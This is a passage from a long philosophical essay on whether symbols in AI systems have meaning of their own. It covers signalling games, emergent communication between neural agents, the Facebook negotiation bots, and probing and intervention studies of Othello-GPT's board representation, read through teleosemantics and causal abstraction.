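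DeepSym supports the claim that a body isn't necessary, at least for categories based on action. The puzzle system had no body, but the same method gave it a code organised around the moves it could make. The robot's network learned from records of objects, actions and effects, so it would presumably have formed the same categories from records of another robot's pokes. Harnad could reply that an arm still had to poke the objects, and that the puzzle code is connected only to pictures of a puzzle.

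Fang claims to have evidence that physical interaction produces better symbols than language does. Using the same untrained symbol layer, the system identified an object's position among 25 in 28.1% of cases with a video-trained encoder, 23.1% with CLIP and 12.5% with an untrained encoder. But the video-trained encoder had only watched videos, so its lead over CLIP can't be due to acting. An encoder trained on the agent's own exploration scored 26.1%. With three runs of each and such small differences, we can't conclude much from these results about whether having a body helps.

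Writing about their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now robot models whose training combines perception, action and success. They name Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from images, language, the state of the robot's body and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps at least some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that achieve something in the world. By contrast, DeepSym's training rewarded only accurate predictions, so whether a tower stood up had no influence on the categories. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on how engineers train the newer models, and they do not identify a particular state that has this role.

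In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from a simple feedback controller, which engineers also tune until it guides behaviour successfully. He says that people judge the success in both cases. The same worry arose with the drinks machine, but Ahmetoglu and colleagues had less freedom than its owners. The researchers decided that the network should predict movement, but the simulated physics then determined whether a prediction was right. A factory could still use the trained encoder to sort cups from other goods, and that job would bring a new standard of error.

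## Signals that artificial agents invent to communicate

In DeepSym, only the system that learned the code used it. When two agents communicate, one produces a signal and the other has to act on it, so a signal can carry the right information and still fail if the receiver does not act on it correctly. The American philosopher David Lewis analysed this situation in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could get meanings among parties who do not already share a language. Artificial agents are a good test of his account because researchers can start them with signals that mean nothing to anyone.

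### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, comes from the American Revolution. A church sexton knows whether British troops are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere, who can see only the lanterns, must decide whether to go home, warn people of an attack by land or warn them of an attack by sea. Both men want Revere's action to match what the troops are doing.

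*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) analyses the simplest version of the game, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. In the lantern story, this leaves out the nights when the troops stay at home and the belfry is dark. The sexton and Revere then each have four strategies. The table gives the chance of a correct warning for each pair of strategies.

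| Sexton's strategy | Revere takes one as land, two as sea | Revere takes one as sea, two as land | Revere always warns of land | Revere always warns of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two for land, one for sea | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always one | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only two of the 16 combinations always succeed. Once the players reach either one, a player who changes strategy alone does worse, so both have a reason to keep using it. One lantern is no better suited to mean land than sea, so its meaning depends only on which of the two combinations the players happened to reach.

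Lewis called such an arrangement a convention. Each party prefers to conform as long as the others do, and a different arrangement would have worked if everyone had followed it. He also required common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows about the arrangement, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Simple software agents have no such knowledge. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, in which successful strategies become more common. Simulated populations can still reach the two successful combinations this way. Millikan does not require rationality either. She defines a convention as a pattern that people copy largely because there is a precedent for it.

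Skyrms measures what a signal conveys by how much it changes the probability of each state. If the sexton uses one lantern for land and two for sea, then

log₂( P(land | one lantern) / P(land) ) = log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

If he always hangs one lantern, the probability of land stays at 0.5, so the signal conveys log₂(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 bits. With unequal chances, the rarer signal conveys more. If only a quarter of the attacks come by sea, two lanterns convey log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits and one lantern conveys log₂(1 / 0.75), about 0.42 bits, for an average of 0.81. Signalling is also harder to establish, because Revere could ignore the belfry, always warn of land, and be right 75% of the time. Shea and colleagues note that simulated populations with unequal chances often end up ignoring the signals.

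### How a signal can be false

In two of the combinations in the table, Revere always gives the wrong warning. The lanterns still convey one bit, since anyone who knew the sexton's strategy could work out where the troops were. Because of cases like this, Shea and colleagues distinguish a signal's informational content from its *functional content*. A signal has functional content only if selection, such as evolution or learning, keeps the sender and receiver in a stable arrangement and the receiver responds to it differently from at least one other signal. That functional content is the state in which the response leaves both parties better off than they would be without signals.

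Suppose a correct warning is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without lanterns, Revere could expect 0.5 at best. Suppose also that the sexton misidentifies the troops one night in ten, so that when one lantern hangs in the belfry, there is a 10% chance they are coming by sea. The lantern still conveys log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits, about an attack by land. On Dretske's strict definition, it no longer carries the information that the attack is by land, because the probability is below 1. But its functional content is still "land", because a warning of land is worth more than 0.5 only when the troops come that way. The single lantern is therefore false when they come by sea.

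Shea and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deception. In their example, high-quality males court females with a costly signal, and some low-quality males send it too, so a female who receives it can't rule out either kind. Mating in response to the signal benefits both parties only when the male is of high quality, so its functional content is that the male is of high quality. When a low-quality male sends it, the signal is false.

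This gives a better answer to the disjunction problem than the image codes allowed, because the receiver's actions and their consequences, not a researcher's choice of readout, limit what the signal can mean. But while survival and reproduction set the payoffs for animals, engineers usually set them for artificial agents, so the worry about the drinks machine's owners still applies.

### The Talking Heads

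The computer scientist Luc Steels tried something similar with machines around the turn of the century, in an experiment called Talking Heads. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2026) calls it a pioneering study. The agents controlled two movable cameras pointed at geometric shapes of different sizes and colours.

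The agents played a guessing game. The speaker chose a shape, found a property that distinguished it from the others in view, such as its position or colour, and produced a word for that property, inventing one if necessary. The hearer then guessed which shape the speaker had chosen. After a success, both agents strengthened the link between the word and the property and weakened competing links. After a failure, the speaker indicated the right shape so that the hearer could learn from it. Over many games, the population developed a shared vocabulary without being given one.

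In a 2008 chapter, "The symbol grounding problem has been solved. So what's next?", Steels relied on experiments of this kind, including ones in which robots agreed on names for colours. He held that the meanings belonged to the agents because they made their own categories from what their cameras recorded and their own words for those categories.

Searle's answer to the robot reply also applies, but it concerns whether the agents understand anything, and solving Harnad's problem doesn't require that they do. The zero semantical commitment condition raises a different difficulty, because Steels's designers wrote the rules of the game and decided what counted as success. The agents had no use for the shapes outside the game, so their words only helped them succeed at a task that people had set. Müller, who also discusses Steels's proposal, concludes that the role of a system's goals needs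 rethinking. Steels has a good case that the agents connected words to things by themselves, but a weaker case that they set their own standard for using the words correctly.

### Neural networks that pick out pictures

Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni had neural networks play the game in 2017. In the basic version, a sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender sent one symbol from a fixed list, the receiver chose a photograph, and both got a reward if it was the target. Learning made rewarded choices more likely, so after a symbol had helped the receiver, the sender was more likely to use it again in similar cases.

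The agents learned to succeed almost every time, and some symbols partly matched broad categories of objects. The game did not require symbols for categories, because the agents could succeed by signaling any visible difference between the two photographs, such as which one was brighter. The researchers therefore also tried a version in which the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two dogs.

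Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni examined such agents more closely in 2018. They checked whether pictures with similar internal vectors in the sender also had similar vectors in the receiver. The two agents' similarities matched almost perfectly, but their vectors did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the pictures. The agents also succeeded when the researchers gave them images of pure noise, which contain no objects. This doesn't prove that the agents ignored objects in photographs, since they might use whatever distinguishes the images they are given. Together with the vector comparison, though, it suggests that the signals tracked low-level properties of the images rather than categories such as "dog".

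These signals do better on the four tests than the bird phrase in DALL-E 2. They carry information about the target, changing the symbol can change which picture the receiver picks, training selected them for guiding that choice, and they can lead the receiver to the wrong picture. They may therefore still have content despite the noise result, which counts against the content a person would be tempted to give them after looking at a few photographs.

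A later experiment shows how much the match with human categories depends on the training. *Grounded Language Acquisition from Object and Action Imagery* (Kubricht, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used people's sketches of 20 kinds of object. The sender turned a sketch into a message of ten symbols. The receiver turned the message into a vector that had to be closer to the vector of the right sketch than to those of 31 other sketches. The sender could choose from 1,024 symbols but ended up using about 30.

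Kubricht and colleagues then trained two classifiers to identify the kind of object from the messages alone. The classifiers scored 31% and 33%, well above the 5% expected from guessing but far below what would be expected if the messages simply named the objects. Each round had 32 sketches but only 20 kinds of object, so some sketches had to show the same kind, and naming the object would not always have been enough to identify the right sketch.

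In another version, the receiver had to match the message to a different sketch of the same kind of object and reject a sketch of another kind. The score rose to 88%, which Kubricht and colleagues attribute to the greater supervision, though the versions also differed in other ways, including the network that processed the sketches. Choosing the pairs required human labels, so people had supplied the categories that the symbols came to follow.

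### Messages built from parts

Harnad thought names acquire meaning only when they can combine to state something. Suppose objects come in four shapes, four colours and four styles, which makes 64 kinds. A language could have 64 unrelated names, or it could have 12 words and combine three of them to name each object. Linguists call the second kind of language *compositional*, because the meaning of a message depends in a regular way on the meanings of its parts.

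In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues gave agents a task with 64 such objects. The agents often succeeded with codes that were not compositional. When an agent had plenty of symbols, it could use them as names for whole objects. A compositional code appeared only when the researchers gave the agents few symbols and stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier parts of the exchange. In 2020, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents could describe new combinations of properties without a very compositional code. They also found that new agents learned the more compositional codes more easily.

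It is also easy to find parts in a message in hindsight. In the label-trained version of the sketch experiment, the message for one seagull was symbol 4 followed by symbol 24 nine times. A method for finding the pixels that support each symbol highlighted the bird's legs first, then its body and head. Kubricht and colleagues interpret this as a description built from parts, though they concede that the message itself is not compositional. If the same symbol goes with the legs, body and head, it isn't a word for any of them.

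The agents' messages about human movements were more varied. One message for jumping jacks contained six different symbols. One of these seemed to follow the torso, and another the feet and knees. But Kubricht and colleagues warn that the same symbol is used differently for different categories, whereas in a compositional language "red" means the same thing in "red square" as in "red circle".

*CtD* (2026) achieves composition by training in two phases. A network first learns to represent basic concepts, then combines them to describe complex objects it has not seen before, even without further training. The method assumes that a basic set of concepts already structures the data in the first phase. The paper leaves for future work the question that matters most for original meaning, which is whether the sender could find those concepts without supervision.

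### The Facebook bots

The best-known story about an invented machine language is mostly wrong. In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech published work on bots that negotiated over books, hats and balls. Each bot had different values for the items and no access to the other's values. The researchers first trained the bots on several thousand negotiations between people, then had them negotiate with each other to learn to get better deals.

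When both bots continued to learn during practice, their messages drifted away from English and became repetitive. Their reward depended on the deal they reached, not on whether their sentences were grammatical. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one bot learn during practice, which kept its messages closer to English.

At the end of July, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage clickbait and irresponsible, and pointed out that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. He had earlier illustrated such drift with an agent that repeats a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Odd-looking text alone does not show that the bots follow such a convention, but researchers could test for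 it by changing one bot's message so that the word appears three times instead of five. If the convention exists, the other bot should offer three items.

### Concept vectors passed between networks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, present CATS Net, which has one module for concepts and another that judges, yes or no, whether a picture belongs to a category. A vector of 20 numbers specifies the category, so the same picture of a boat on a beach can get a yes for both "lifeboat" and "seashore", each with its own vector.

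The concept module turns this vector into a control signal, and the network multiplies each of its features of the picture by the corresponding number in the signal. In an example from the paper, features of (1, 2, 3, 4) and a control signal of (−0.3, 1.2, −0.1, −0.4) give (−0.3, 2.4, −0.3, −1.6). The signal strengthens some features and weakens or reverses others. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the concept vectors, holding the other fixed each time. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (2023) describes a very similar design.

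After the network was trained on 1,000 categories, its accuracy on new pictures was between 86% and 100% for each category, compared with 50% for guessing. When Guo and colleagues used random vectors and never adjusted them, the average accuracy was only about two percentage points lower. An arbitrary vector can therefore serve as the name of a category. The arrangement of the vectors mattered much more in a smaller network with one layer in each module, where accuracy was 95% with learned vectors and 79% with random ones.

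To test communication, Guo and colleagues trained a teacher network on 100 categories and a student network on 99 of them. A third network learned from the 99 shared categories to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's. The researchers then gave the student a translation of the teacher's vector for the category it hadn't learned, such as "apple". Across 100 pairs of networks, an average of 73% of the student's yes-or-no judgements were correct.

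This is good evidence that the vectors contain information another network can use, because the student's own weights did not change. It is weaker evidence of invented communication, because the teacher and student did not develop a convention between them. The researchers trained the translator and specified which vectors belonged to the same category. The categories came from labelled pictures, since each yes or no in training depended on a human label.

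Guo and colleagues trained their concept-forming network on pictures alone, and it received features from an image network that had already been trained. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026) incorrectly describes it as forming concepts from raw data "like sight and sound".

They also compared the concept vectors with human brain activity, using scans of 26 people who had named pictures of 95 objects. For each of the 4,465 pairs of objects, they measured how much the brain activity differed and how much the network's two vectors differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. They focused on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to recognise objects, and statistically removed the similarity that the image features already explained. The remaining correlation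 was statistically significant but small.

Their correlations with models of human meaning were also weak. With the results of 30 networks averaged, the correlation was 0.29 for a model drawn from people's judgements of similarity, and 0.14 for one with 65 features based on neuroscience. A correlation of 0.29 means that one ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. For single networks, the averages were 0.06 to 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.04. Noise in brain scans lowers any correlation with them, so the results don't rule out a closer resemblance. They do support the claim that objects with similar vectors have a slight tendency to produce similar brain activity.

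### Naming games in 2026

In a naming game, a population of agents has to agree on a word for each object. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues used up to 20 agents, each with a language model, a private memory and CLIP. The objects were computer-generated images of strange creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, a speaker chose an image and gave an invented word for it, and a hearer who saw the same image chose a word from its own vocabulary. The round succeeded if the words matched. Both agents then updated their confidence in their words.

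In one run with five agents and five images, the agents first succeeded in round 35 and had no failures after round 165. Reaching 95% consensus took an average of 16 rounds for two agents with three images, and 4,572 rounds for 20 agents with ten images. The system also linked each invented word to English words with nearby CLIP vectors, so those links came from the captions CLIP was trained on.

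In Lewis's game, Revere needed the lanterns because he couldn't see the troops, but the hearer in this game already has the image. The invented word doesn't help the hearer find anything or choose an act that suits the object. The agents gain only the agreement itself, so the experiment shows how a convention spreads more than how a word comes to be about a rock.

Agents may also agree in large part because they process images in the same way. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught agents nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", as names for categories of pictures. Every agent used the same fixed image network. The simplest learner averaged the vectors of the examples for each word, then gave a new picture the word with the closest average. The agents learned a word easily when it stood for one category, and fairly well when it covered two that looked alike. When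 it covered two categories that looked very different, their accuracy fell nearly to chance.

Vera then chose pairs of categories that looked alike but differed in meaning, or the reverse. Visual distance accounted for about 25% of the variation in accuracy that semantic relatedness left unexplained, while semantic relatedness added only 0.2%. Agents that had learned from different examples came to share a vocabulary, but a comparison with agents that received no feedback from each other showed that this was mainly because they used the same image network. Agreeing on words did not substantially change the agents' internal representations.

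Agents with different senses are therefore a harder test. In Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, two agents received pictures, sounds and simulated signals from inside a body, such as a heartbeat. They grouped these into emotion categories and exchanged signs for them. The listener never learned whether a round had succeeded. It accepted the speaker's sign with probability

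r = min( 1, P(z | speaker's sign) / P(z | listener's sign) )

where z is the listener's own internal state. If that state has a probability density of 0.2 under the speaker's sign and 0.5 under the listener's, the listener switches signs with probability 0.4. If the speaker's sign fits better, it always switches.

With this exchange, the agents' categories became more alike than they did without communication or when the listener did not choose which signs to accept. This happened even when the two simulated bodies reacted differently. As in Vera's experiment, the signs changed more than the codes for sights, sounds and bodily signals. Agents can therefore share a sign without having the same internal state. The "emotions" were categories of simulated measurements, so sharing a sign for them does not show that either agent felt anything.

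## A board-game model trained only on lists of moves

In the signalling games, a signal got part of its content from a receiver that acted on it. A single network can contain something similar if its later layers use what its earlier layers compute. Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is a much-studied example. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, then searched its internal vectors for a representation of the board.

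Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, B4 and C4 are white, and D4 is black, Black can play A4 and turn B4 and C4 black. A disc's colour therefore depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

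### Finding the board in the vectors

Li and colleagues gave the model a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

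Each of the model's eight layers produces a vector of 512 numbers for the game so far. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from this vector whether a given square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer.

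To change a white disc on E6 to black, the researchers then adjusted the vector in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat this at each later layer because the network partly undid the change. If eight moves were legal on the altered board, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the vectors alone. Each wrong prediction adds two errors, so 0.12 is equivalent to one wrong prediction in about 6 cases out of 100.

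Another 1,000 cases used boards that no series of legal moves can produce, so these boards could not have appeared in training. The average number of errors was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents the board linearly, in terms of whose turn it is. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, reached an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for black, white and empty.

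A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportions, but it cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour from them. A probe with a hidden layer can. The relative code is also convenient for predicting moves, because the rule about trapping discs is the same for both players once the discs are sorted into mine and yours.

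With this code, Nanda and colleagues could intervene by adding a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where x is the model's vector, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. When they changed the owner of a disc, the average was 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, it was 0.02, against 2.73.

So the model's code for the board differed from the one researchers first looked for. "Belongs to the side about to move" would be a more accurate translation of it than "mine", since Othello-GPT isn't a player and predicts the moves of both sides.

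Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested these results against a stricter baseline than an untrained network. Someone who knew which player had placed each disc, but ignored all the changes of colour, could already classify 80% of squares correctly. Garg calls this figure the floor, and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

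The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below the 0.80 floor set by ignoring colour changes, which gives (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20 = −0.30. This result is therefore no evidence that the model keeps track of those changes. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, covering 92% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. Under the stricter test, there is still evidence for a board code, but only for one that represents pieces as mine or yours.

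### Piecemeal rules

Othello-GPT has to compute the current board from the whole list of moves in eight layers. A game can last 60 moves, so the model has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, as a person following the game would.

It seems to do so with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers found in a single neuron, one of the network's basic units. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the codes for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. But the rule does not check the colours on B4 and C4. A4 might have been legal only because it flipped pieces along a diagonal, leaving the row unchanged. Other parts of the network would then have to correct the result.

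Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with at most four levels of questions to predict the neuron's activity from the state of the board. In the sixth of the eight layers, which they number 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that responded to a particular pattern of discs, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help the model predict moves that their pattern makes legal. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its original probability, and Singh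 and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms that they missed.

Piecemeal rules aren't by themselves evidence that the model lacks a code for the board. A commenter on the blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that a collection of such rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. People judge distance from several rough cues, such as overlap and apparent size, and the result is still a judgement about distance.

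The rules are a bigger problem if they let the model predict moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had the whole board right and which first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the model may not need to know much about the discs. Changing the board code in late positions still changed the predictions to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and the rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly concludes that a network can contain a model of the board that explains only part of what the network does.

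### One board reached by two lists

Players can often reach the same board by making moves in a different order. If a model's predictions depend on the board, it should allow the same continuations after either order. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this by taking two lists of moves that lead to the same board and looking for a continuation that the model accepts after one list but rejects after the other.

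The result depends on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games that people played in competitions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that this version does not treat the same board as the same state, while the version trained on random games does. The competition version also produces mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced by other legal ones.

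Even the version trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the top prediction.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how trained models handle a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other lists of moves. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The Othello models instead tended to group lists by which moves were legal next. Two boards with discs arranged differently but the same legal moves were likely to get the same label.

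This is evidence that the model does not most readily use the board when it is trained on something new. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks an encoding of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that this encoding is complete by the middle layers. Further training might rely mainly on the last layers, where the model may already have converted the information about discs into information about moves.

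Yuan and Søgaard are more confident. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they trained seven language models on Othello. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. The models' internal vectors were also very similar, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence of a board model than the earlier probes. But models trained on the same lists could resemble each other because of what they had learned about lists. The interventions are better evidence because they test what the model does with the code.

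### Teleosemantics

The theories of content that fit this case best are based on what a state is for. According to *teleosemantics*, from the Greek word for purpose, a state is about whatever it was selected to carry information about.

Ruth Millikan's version starts from what she calls the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. The nerve signal that triggers the tongue also occurs when someone throws a lead pellet, so it correlates more closely with small dark things than with food. But snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they caught food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

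In Othello-GPT, the later layers are the consumer of the board code. Suppose they predict A4 because the code marks D4 as "mine", with two of the opponent's discs between D4 and A4. Such predictions reduced the error in training because D4 did belong to the player about to move. So the content of the code is that D4 belongs to the player whose turn it is.

Nicholas Shea gives a different version in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with the *task functions* of the whole system, which are outcomes that it produces reliably in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or deliberate design has made stable. He then asks which information inside the system explains how it produces those outcomes. Shea doesn't require a separate consumer for each state, so his account is easier to apply to a network in which many layers read and rewrite the same vector.

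For Othello-GPT, the outcome is the prediction of a legal move, and the state of the relevant squares explains how the network arrives at it. Li and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by measuring how much a predicted move depended on the code for each square. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the model trained on competition games, where the players were trying to win. The models' use of the code therefore varied with what training rewarded.

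Both versions also explain why a successful probe is not enough to show that a network represents the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that even a single-layer network has a linear code for the board, but that only deeper networks use it to make predictions. In the shallow network, the code carries information about the squares but doesn't help to choose a move, so neither Millikan nor Shea would have grounds for saying that the code represents the squares.

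### The vector grounding problem

Harnad exempted neural networks from the symbol grounding problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a similar problem applies to them. A language model turns text into vectors and vectors back into text. The vectors' positions reflect how people use words, so they are not arbitrary, but they could still reflect only how words relate to other words. The *vector grounding problem* is to explain how such a vector could be about anything outside the text without a person to interpret it.

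They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- *Referential* grounding connects a state to the thing in the world that it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to perception and action.
- *Relational* grounding connects it to other words or representations, as a dictionary does.
- *Communicative* grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
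- *Epistemic* grounding connects what a system says to a reliable source of facts, such as a database.

Only referential grounding explains what a vector is about. For example, a chatbot that looks up every answer in an encyclopaedia has epistemic grounding, but its vectors could still be about nothing.

Their two conditions for referential grounding are that a state carries information about the thing and that selection kept the state because it carries that information. These conditions follow the teleosemantic pattern. Much of their case concerns models that people have trained further by rating the answers. If raters prefer true answers to false ones, this training favours internal states that carry information about the world over states that only help to imitate text.

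They also think that plain prediction can be enough in limited domains, and Othello-GPT shows how. The model receives only moves, but the legal next moves depend on the discs on the board. A state that carries information about the discs therefore improves the predictions, so training strengthens it. The probes are evidence for the first condition. The interventions and the growth of the code during training are less direct evidence for the second, because they show that the model now uses the code, but not exactly why training kept it.

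Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, however, took the Othello-GPT experiments to show that language models build models of the world, and he connected this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses his view and replies that a system may reason well with a model it has acquired and still lack a particular way of acquiring another. The experiments show that Othello-GPT understands only if "understanding" means no more than using its board code.

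### Causal abstraction and misrepresentation

The fourth test is whether a code can be wrong. To apply it, we have to distinguish an error in the code from an error elsewhere in the network, and *causal abstraction* provides a way to do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to say when a complicated system carries out a simpler computation.

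One of their examples is a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, and B₂ is 1 if the last two match. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. They also give a neural network that computes the same output, but it has no single unit for B₁. It has two units instead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the first two inputs match, and otherwise one of them is 1. So "h₁ equals h₂" is a candidate translation of "B₁ is 1".

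An *interchange intervention* tests the translation by inserting values from a run on one input into a run on another. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C is 0. With inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Inserting these two values into the first run should make both pairs count as mismatched and change C to 1. If the network's output changes as predicted for every such swap, the two units together play the role of B₁.

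In general, the network L carries out the simpler computation H if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model, and τ translates the network's values into the simple model's. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention on the simple model and running that model.

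For Othello-GPT, the simple model has two steps. It works out the board from the moves, then works out the legal moves from the board. If the network matched this model exactly, its board code would never be wrong. A misrepresentation is a case where the match fails in the first step but holds in the second:

π(z) ≠ B(m), and the prediction fits π(z)

where m is the list of moves, B(m) is the true board, z is the network's state, and π(z) is the board that z stands for under the translation.

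Suppose D4 belongs to the opponent but the code marks it as "mine", and the model predicts A4, which would be legal only if D4 were mine. The code then misrepresents D4, and the model has used the wrong information. If the code had marked D4 correctly and the model still predicted A4, the error would be in a later step, not in the code.

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues create such false states on purpose by intervening on the model, and its predictions change to match. To find errors that arise naturally, researchers could wait for an illegal prediction, read the board code, correct only the square that is wrong, and see whether the illegal prediction disappears. They could sort the illegal predictions using the categories of Cao and colleagues, who distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal if it were the other player's turn.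 If an error in the code is responsible, a move onto an occupied square suggests that the code marks the square as empty, and a move that would be legal for the other player suggests that "mine" and "yours" are swapped in the code. Late in the game, when the model can find moves without the full board, some illegal predictions may have nothing to do with the code.

Researchers have to settle on a translation before they look for errors. Otherwise they could widen "mine" to cover every case in which the code occurs, and the disjunction problem would return. Geiger and colleagues also warn that looser limits on translation can allow too many claims about representation. The code for mine and yours does well here, because a simple linear translation works for nearly every square.

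### Whose purpose training serves

Engineers decided that Othello-GPT should predict legal moves, so its standard of success may be as borrowed as the drinks machine's. Someone who thinks the model's symbols have meaning of their own can reply that the engineers chose only the goal. No one specified a state for "mine", and the first researchers to look for a representation of the board inside the model used the wrong categories. The drinks machine's owners could change what state Q meant by moving the machine to Panama, but nobody could turn "mine" into "black" just by deciding to read it that way, because the model's predictions would not change to match.

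This reply explains the content of the code once the goal is given, but it does not explain the goal. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets starves, whereas an illegal prediction has no effect on Othello-GPT after training ends. It had an effect during training only because people had written a procedure that adjusted the weights. The reply will therefore not convince anyone who thinks that original meaning requires a system for which something is at stake. Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions do not require this, since they count training as a form of selection.

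### Boards or lists of moves

The rules and the list of moves determine the board. "D4 is mine" is therefore true exactly when "the list is one of those that leave D4 as mine" is true, so information alone cannot settle which of the two a symbol means, just as counting animals cannot separate having a heart from having kidneys. The objection is stronger for the random games, because a program generated them and there were no physical discs. The competition games were real matches, but the model trained on them encodes the board less accurately.

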